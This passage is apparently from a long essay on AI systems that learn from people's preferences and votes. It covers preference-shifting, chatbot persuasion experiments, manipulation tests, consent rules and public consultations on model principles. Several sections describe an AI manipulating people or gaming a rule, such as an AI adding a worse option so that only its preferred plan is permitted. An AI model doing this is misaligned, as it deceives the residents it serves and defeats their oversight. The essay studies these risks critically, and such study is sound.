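The same thing could happen to a town. Suppose 55 per cent of residents prefer roads to buses, so the AI widens the roads and cuts the bus service. More people buy cars, and a year later 65 per cent prefer roads. The AI was only following its latest survey and did not aim to change anyone's mind, but its next decision will be based partly on preferences that its last decision changed.

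Asking again works better if people can change their minds for reasons outside the AI's control. Residents who visit a town with good buses, or read a newspaper that the AI does not write, may answer differently the next time. They would have fewer of these opportunities if the AI controlled more of their surroundings. A survey that asked only whether people want more or less of the current policy would also miss people who had never seen the alternative.

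### When every possible self must approve

The last objective in the table, unambiguous desirability, avoids choosing between a person's selves. The AI may follow a plan only if, for every set of preferences θ the person could come to have,

expected score of the plan by θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing by θ.

Among the plans that pass, it picks one that cannot be made better for one self without making it worse for another. This allows influence that all the selves welcome, such as teaching a skill that nobody would regret learning.

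In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only option that passes, because his original self objects to every conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues accept that this may happen often. A town that acts only when every resident agrees has a similar problem, but here people who may never exist also have a veto. For example, a school could not teach a subject if even one pupil might later wish they had never studied it.

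Doing nothing is not always a neutral starting point either. The town's AI has to produce a budget, so its designers must decide whether "nothing" means last year's spending, equal shares or no spending at all. If they choose last year's budget, every possible self has to agree before anything changes, even if that budget treated people badly.

The rule can also be too permissive. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can frighten him about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. The rule allows this because each version of Charlie rates drinking two units above drinking one. But the score he gives at the time falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still short of his new target. The rule leaves out the harm of making him more anxious, because it compares drinking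 one unit with drinking two only within each version of Charlie.

### Governing how preferences develop

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that designers should stop treating preferences as a target and instead control how an AI affects the way preferences develop. They distinguish passing wants, practical goals, a person's sense of identity and lasting values, which can conflict. Someone might want a cigarette, plan to give up smoking and think of themselves as an athlete. An AI that learned only from the wish for a cigarette could strengthen that wish and weaken the other two.

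Under one proposal, a person's preferences should develop in ways that are coherent, grounded in good evidence, protected from manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. When it is unclear what people will want, the AI should also leave them more able to act. The proposal allows education and therapy, which a ban on all influence would prevent.

But the conditions are hard to apply without deciding in advance which changes are good. Bob, a conspiracy theorist, could have coherent beliefs and endorse them after hours of reflection. The requirement for good evidence would rule them out, but then someone has to judge the evidence. That may be acceptable for a claim about vaccines, but it is much less acceptable for a dispute about whether a town should value quiet streets or lively ones.

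Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that, because preferences change, they cannot serve as the target for an AI with broad responsibilities. They propose that the AI follow agreed standards for its role instead, which avoids part of the problem. If the town's AI has to meet a fixed standard for damp or road safety, it gains nothing by persuading residents to care less about either. It could still gain by persuading them to lower the standard when it comes up for review, unless someone else runs the review.

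### How much chatbots change votes

These arguments matter more if an AI can change what people want. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. AIhub reports that in the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. It reports that opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by about 10 points. These effects are larger than those researchers usually find for video adverts, and about a third of the change remained more than a month later.

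*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. In the study that compared the leading models, a conversation moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

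They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of the much larger GPT-4o. An AI rewarded for winning votes could learn from the same kind of data and would not need to be especially powerful.

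The most persuasive chatbots made many factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while tailoring arguments to the person added less than half a point on average. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. If designers reward only the change in opinion, a false claim gets the same reward as an equally persuasive true one.

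In these experiments, people had agreed to a conversation about politics, and in Lin and colleagues' study they knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

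Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. If people had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion would have moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero. The open conversation would have moved it by 21 points.

The difference arose partly because four in ten people in the secret group never received an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But even among people who did receive one because of the instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068. Users whose conversations gave the chatbot more than twice as many openings were no more persuaded than the others. A passing remark seems to persuade people much less than a sustained argument does.

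This is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily rewrite its users' politics without their noticing, but weaker evidence about an AI that learns from votes. Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be restrained and gave it a single issue, and it did not learn from its successes. A town's AI could try thousands of messages over many years and keep the ones that worked. It could also change what people want without talking to them, for example if it cuts the bus service and they buy cars.

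### Whether all politics does this

One reply is that all politics changes preferences. Candidates make speeches to win votes, and people don't conclude that elections are worthless. Kanwal and Tran add that schools try to develop values such as tolerance and health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. An AI that was never allowed to affect what people want could hardly do anything.

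The reply is right that influence is not wrong in itself. The incentive is not new either, because a politician who wants to be re-elected has the same reason to change voters' minds. But voters have protections against politicians that they might not have against the AI. A candidate faces opponents who have strong reason to expose misleading claims, and journalists and courts that the candidate does not control. Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the two large studies, that the case for democratic persuasion depends on people being able to consider reliable information about many positions.

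The town's AI could be the only persuader with access to every resident, and it would also run the survey and spend the money according to the result. It would be more like a mayor who owns the only newspaper, counts the votes, and rewrites the front page for each reader until support goes up. We would not accept that mayor's large majority as proof of good government, even if every reader sincerely agreed with the paper.

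Rival AIs could restore some competition, but the contest could still be unfair. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in written conversations. It warns that contests now decided by human reasoning and effort could depend instead on who has the most powerful AI. If an AI that proposed a new road could talk to everyone at once, and the group opposing the road had only volunteers, the opposition would do little to balance the argument.

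### Informing and manipulating

Bob's case looks like manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues show that a welcome change can have the same mathematical structure. Suppose Diana is too tired to exercise and does not want an AI trainer to nudge her. After some nudging, she has more energy and is glad of it. Like Bob's, her scores can show a loss when judged by her original preferences and gains when judged by her later ones. To tell which of them the AI had helped, someone would need to know how the change came about as well as the scores.

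Later approval is a poor test, because Bob also approves of what happened to him. Earlier consent does better with these two cases. Diana might have hired the trainer because she knew she would need a push, while Bob would have refused. But requiring consent would rule out some good influence. Someone with a lifelong prejudice may refuse to hear the argument that would change their mind, and be grateful later that a friend made it anyway.

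The AI's claims should also be accurate, but accuracy is not enough. David Rand, a senior author on both large persuasion studies, told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". The town's AI could truthfully tell residents that a new road would save them four minutes a day without mentioning that the road would close the library. Residents who supported the road might then be voting for something they did not want.

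Another test is whether the influence would still work if people could see what the AI was doing. An AI that tells residents damp causes asthma passes this test, because they still have a good reason to repair the flats when they know why it told them. Choosing the order of survey questions to raise the score fails, because most people would discount the result once they knew. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that people are harder to persuade when they suspect an agenda. But openness cannot replace accuracy, because the open conversations about basic income were very persuasive and would have been even if they had relied on a false claim that nobody checked.

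A reasonable view is that an AI informs people when it gives them true and relevant reasons on both sides, and they would not feel tricked if they learned how it chose those reasons. It manipulates them when its success depends on something they do not know or cannot resist. Many cases fall in between. For example, a photograph of a child in a damp bedroom is accurate and relevant, but it may move people more than the number of damp bedrooms justifies.

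### Whether a survey could tell

Survey totals cannot show why opinion changed, but a survey could ask people whether the AI had tried to influence them. Velez and colleagues did this, and users of the secretly persuasive chatbot rated it slightly higher than users of the ordinary one did for "trying to persuade" and "feeling biased", by about 0.13 and 0.12 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend it, but trusted it just as much. Researchers would need roughly 950 users of each chatbot to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one for "trying to persuade". They could not make this comparison within a town where everyone used the same AI.

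People can also misjudge whether an AI is biased. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw chatbots that flattered their opinions as unbiased and those that challenged them as biased. In a survey about bias, residents might therefore report an AI that argued with them, honestly or not, and fail to report one that pushed them further the way they already leaned.

Optimising for ratings could make the problem worse. Velez and colleagues used a reward model to score both kinds of reply to the same 437 opening messages, as a rough guide to what users would like. The replies written under the secret instruction scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones. So rewarding an AI for both high ratings and changed votes might favour persuasion that people are less likely to notice.

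The town could better measure the AI's influence by sending its messages about the road to a randomly chosen half of residents and comparing support for the road between the two halves. With only 50 people in each half, chance alone would typically move the gap in support by about 10 points, so this needs a larger town or many repeated tests. Residents who received the messages might also talk to those who did not, which would hide part of the effect.

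The comparison would show how much the messages changed opinion, but someone would have to read them to judge whether they did so fairly. Velez and colleagues point out that secret persuasion must appear in what a chatbot says, so outside auditors could ask it the same questions over time and check whether its answers change. This is harder if the AI treats a few vulnerable people differently, as Williams and colleagues' model did, because the auditors would have to resemble those people.

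Auditors could then use a second survey to estimate how much of a change in opinion depended on what the AI left out. Suppose support for the road rose from 45 to 52 per cent after the messages, and an independent group then told residents about the library. If support fell back to 46 per cent, most of the rise probably depended on residents not knowing about the library. If it fell only to 51, the omission probably mattered little. The test would work only for omissions the group had found, and only if residents trusted the group enough to listen.

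## Votes as permission instead of measurement

Even if the AI's messages make support for the road a poor measure of what residents want, a vote for the road can still give the council permission to build. On this view, elections authorise people to act, limit what they may do and let voters remove them, but don't have to reveal what the public as a whole wants.

### Riker and Mackie

William Riker defended this view in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). He thought Arrow's theorem ruled out "populism", by which he meant the belief that votes reveal a popular will and that governments ought to carry it out. He noted that the winner can depend on the voting rule and, when there is a majority cycle, on who sets the agenda. Voters may also misreport their preferences, so nobody can be sure from the result alone that it matches what most people want. Riker kept a more modest "liberal" view,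 in which elections only have to let voters remove officials some of the time. The risk of losing their jobs gives officials a reason not to abuse their power.

Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn objected in 1986 that arbitrary results would undermine this view too. In the budget example, a mayor who funded A would lose to a challenger who promised C. A mayor who funded C would lose to one who promised B, and a mayor who funded B would lose to one who promised A. If mayors lose whatever they do, the threat of losing gives them no reason to do better, so even the modest view works only if votes depend on how officials behave.

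Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) argues that election results usually do reflect what voters want, because cycles are rare and realistic preferences tend to give similar results under any sensible voting rule. Mackie also re-examined Riker's historical cases, including the 1860 presidential election, which Abraham Lincoln won with 40 per cent of the vote. Riker had estimated that, in two-way contests, Stephen Douglas would have beaten Lincoln, Lincoln would have beaten John Bell, and Bell would have beaten Douglas. Riker assumed that most of Lincoln's voters preferred Bell to Douglas. Mackie thought many more of them preferred Douglas, in which case Douglas would have beaten both and there was no cycle.

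Barbaro and Kurella found only one cycle in 253 elections, which supports Mackie. But his reply helps the modest view at least as much as the populist one. A vote can clearly show that people reject a government and still be too imprecise for a machine to learn from it which of a million policies they would like best.

### Voting on the rules

Under this approach, the town's residents would vote on a charter for the AI. The charter might require it to keep every flat free of damp, forbid it to campaign, and specify who can suspend it and who can change the charter. The AI would then draw up budgets within those rules, and its designers would not reward it for winning approval.

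Without that reward, the AI has much less reason to send persuasive messages. But the town could accidentally bring the incentive back by replacing its AI after every lost vote and keeping copies of those that survived. This would select for AIs that were good at winning votes, even if nobody had told them to try.

Residents could also vote on how the AI is made. Bachmann and colleagues list decisions the public could make, including what data to collect, how to label it and what to train the system to optimise. They accept that some choices, such as the type of model, are too technical for most people, who might rely on civil society groups or regulators to represent them.

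Residents have not really approved a charter if nobody told them it lets the AI sell the park, just as a patient has not really consented to an operation if the surgeon hid the risks. Residents must also be able to withdraw their permission, so the AI must not decide when they next vote. Requiring a supermajority to change the charter would make it more stable but could trap residents with a bad one.

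Voting is only partly like a patient consenting to an operation, because nobody can consent to an operation on a neighbour. If 60 residents approve the charter and 40 oppose it, the charter still binds the 40, and the consent of the 60 does not explain why it should.

### Justifying the rules to everyone

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that people who build an AI must be able to justify what it does to everyone it affects, including people with very different values. They propose that AI should follow principles that come from a fair process. Following the user's intentions is not enough, because other people have claims too, and good qualities chosen by developers, such as helpfulness and honesty, leave many conflicts unsettled. On this view, the 40 residents could accept the charter, although they voted against it, because the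 process had treated their claims fairly.

This idea belongs to a tradition called *contractualism*, which judges rules by whether people could justify them to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), we compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. That would favour repairing the damp flats over building the tennis courts. The courts won on total satisfaction because the tenants had stopped minding the damp. But a tenant whose flat damages their health has a stronger objection to the courts than any one tennis player has to the repairs, however many players there are.

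People also disagree about which processes are fair. One vote per resident, an equal say for each district and a veto for the people most affected could each produce a different charter. If the residents vote on which process to use, they need a process for that vote. In practice, they can start with procedures that most residents already accept and revise those later. This is a reasonable start, but it is less reassuring to people whom the existing procedures treat badly.

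Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI should follow standards suited to its role. This would avoid some of the disagreement, because people wouldn't need to settle on one set of values for every system. The people affected by a budgeting AI could agree that it should keep accurate accounts and treat districts evenly, as a good treasurer would, without agreeing on what a tutoring AI should teach.

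However, the accepted standards for a role can be wrong. In 1961, Donald Oken found that about 90 per cent of doctors at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues put the same questions to doctors in the 1970s, 97 per cent preferred to tell patients. An AI that followed the standards of a good doctor in 1961 would have hidden the diagnosis, although surveys had already found that most patients wanted to know. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that they want the people affected to negotiate the standards, which would have given patients a say, but those people would then need a way to settle their disagreements.

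### Rules for collective consent

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* studies how to turn individual consent into collective consent. Each person says how much they value each option and which options they would accept. A rule then produces a list of permitted options, which can include every option or none, and somebody chooses from that list later. The paper gives three reasons for leaving an option off: too few people accept it, it imposes too much on a minority, or a clearly better option is available.

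The simplest rule permits any option that enough people accept. In the budget example, if each resident accepts their first and second choices but not their third, 67 residents accept A, 68 accept B and 65 accept C. A threshold of one-half permits all three plans, and a threshold of two-thirds permits A and B. A threshold of 70 per cent permits none, which would leave the town without a budget.

A threshold treats a mild objection the same as a desperate one. To protect minorities, the paper adapts a rule by the economist Hervé Moulin that gives each group a power to block in proportion to its size. A group that makes up a share *s* of the population can block an option if

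- nobody in the group accepts it, and
- everyone in the group prefers more than a share 1 − *s* of all the options to it.

A's 35 supporters can block C because they all prefer the other two plans. That is about 66.7 per cent of the options, and they need more than 65 per cent. B's 33 supporters need more than 67 per cent to block A, so they fall just short. C's 32 supporters need more than 68 per cent to block B, so they also fall short. The AI may therefore fund A or B.

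But suppose the AI adds B2, the slightly worse copy of B. B's supporters now prefer three of the four plans, or 75 per cent, to A, so they can block A. A's supporters still block C, and C's supporters block B2, so only B is permitted. An AI with the goal of funding B could therefore get permission for B alone by adding a worse copy of it to the list.

Thresholds avoid this problem because they apply to each option separately. The paper proves that they are the only rules that do this, treat all people equally and all options equally, and never penalise an option for gaining acceptance. It also proves that, under some further conditions, any rule that gives minorities some protection must block every option that the adapted version of Moulin's rule blocks. Residents who want that protection therefore need to control which options go on the list.

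### Two public consultations

Two AI companies have asked the public about the rules for their models. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) had members of the public write principles and then trained a language model on them. The AI company Anthropic ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

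The participants used a version of Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and anything offensive, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275 statements. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to do so.

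To choose between the statements, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of each group that agreed with it. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.72. This gives the two groups equal influence even if one is much larger. The researchers kept the top 95 ideas to match the number in Anthropic's own list, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A longer list would have included more divisive statements.

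"Collective Constitutional AI" trained one model on the public's principles and another, otherwise identical, on Anthropic's. The two lists shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and did about as well as the other at mathematics and language.

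Its answers to political survey questions were also 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to Americans' answers than the other model's were. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. If so, it resembled the public less because it was impartial, as the public had asked. A system that measured people's opinions and imitated them would have missed what they wanted from an AI.

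The researchers did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles, and participants did not say what it should do when two principles conflicted. The project did have a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024, the company took a principle about disability rights from the project and added it to the list it used to train Claude 3.

OpenAI gave participants less control over the questions in its 2025 consultation. It chose the prompts and generated the responses. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and could also write their own criteria for a good response. The 80 per cent agreement with OpenAI's rules therefore depends partly on which prompts it chose. Participants disagreed with the rules most often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

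According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants wanted the models to tailor political content more closely, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It put off a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

OpenAI had good reason to be cautious about political targeting, because someone who ranks four responses to one prompt does not see what would happen if a model wrote millions of tailored messages. But the company could have explained this risk to the participants and asked them again. As in Huang and colleagues' project, the public's answers were advice, because participants could not refuse a rule.

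Neither company appears to have repeated its consultation in the same form, though OpenAI has extended its work. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned participants' criteria into scoring guides for responses. They then asked 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before, to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching about 75 per cent of its comparisons. This tested how well the guides captured people's preferences, but participants did not vote on a rule.

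In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI still writes the document and sets its boundaries.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new set of principles, *Claude's Constitution*, which it calls "the final authority on our vision for Claude". Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). These exercises reached many more people than the 2024 project, but they did not ask the public to vote on principles.

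### Improving the answers through discussion

Huang and colleagues suggest that letting participants discuss the statements could have produced more considered principles. The political scientist James Fishkin developed *deliberative polls* for this purpose. A random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts, and then answer the survey again.

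In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. Republicans' support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, while a comparison group that did not attend changed much less.

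Discussion may also make cycles less likely. Christian List and colleagues (2013) found in a series of deliberative polls that people's rankings came closer to being single-peaked after discussion, especially on less prominent issues. People can agree on what a dispute is about, such as how much to spend, while still disagreeing about the answer. That would not help with the town's budget if the three blocs wanted money for different things.

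AI can help run such discussions. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind built a system that reads the opinions of a small group and drafts statements they might all support. It predicts how each person would rank the drafts, combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule and shows the group the winner. The system then writes a new version based on the group's criticisms. In experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and groups were often less divided afterwards.

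People can agree because they have learned something, but also because the wording is vague or because they all share the same error. The system does not check facts. Its designers trained it to write statements that people endorse, and that training could also reward it for persuading them.

Deliberation rests on the assumptions that people's answers improve when they hear more arguments and that a few hundred participants can speak for everyone else. British Columbia tested the second assumption. In 2004, an assembly of 160 citizens spent most of a year studying voting systems and recommended a new one by 146 votes to 7. In a referendum the next year, 58 per cent of voters supported it, just short of the required 60 per cent. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39 per cent supported it. The assembly's conclusion may have been better informed than the public's, but the assembly could not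 give permission on the public's behalf.

### Predicting what people would want

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, rather than their present answers. The AI would predict where their thinking would lead and act only where their predicted wishes agreed. Wishes that conflicted, or that the AI could not predict confidently, would have less influence on what it did.

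This assumes that there is a fact about what each person would want, that the machine can work it out, and that people would agree often enough for the results to be useful. The first assumption is doubtful if the order in which people learn things affects what they end up wanting. A resident who hears about children with asthma and then about the cost of repairs might reach a different view from one who hears the same facts in reverse, and somebody would have to decide which order to use.

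Better information also might not produce agreement. If the combined rankings of fully informed residents still formed a cycle among the three plans, the machine would have to leave the budget undecided or use an aggregation rule.

Predicted wishes are not permission either. A doctor who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation after reading the research still has to ask. Yudkowsky considered a similar safeguard, a "last judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and stop the process but not change the result. That would protect people from an obvious disaster, but one person would be deciding for everyone.

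A prediction can still be useful before people vote. If the AI predicts that residents would oppose the road once they knew it would close the library, it can tell them about the closure and let them decide. The AI would then use its prediction to improve their answer without replacing it.

### Acting between votes

A more serious problem for the permission approach is that an AI still has to choose among the permitted options. Suppose the charter permits plans A and B. The AI could toss a coin, but that treats them as equally good. It could choose whichever plan is closer to last year's, but that favours people who did well last year. If it picks the plan with the higher predicted satisfaction, it is again maximising satisfaction, but only among the permitted plans.

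Votes are also rare compared with decisions. An AI that made 50 spending decisions a day would make more than 18,000 between one annual vote and the next. No charter could anticipate all of them. If a flood cut off two streets overnight and the AI had one repair crew, it would have to decide whose need was greater, because waiting for a vote would leave both streets cut off.

Residents would soon tire of answering if the AI asked them whenever the rules ran out. For most of these decisions, though, it needs only a modest view of welfare. People who disagree about what makes a life go well can usually agree that a family without clean water needs help before a family with a blocked driveway. In some cases, the AI would still have to weigh one resident's safety against another's livelihood.

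Limits can also reduce the damage if the AI's view is wrong. Suppose it underestimates how much people value the library, and the charter forbids it to cut any service's budget by more than 5 per cent a year. The library would lose at most 5 per cent of its budget before residents could vote to stop the cuts. Without the limit, the AI could close the library in a single year. But if residents never noticed or objected, ten annual cuts of 5 per cent would still remove about 40 per cent of the budget.
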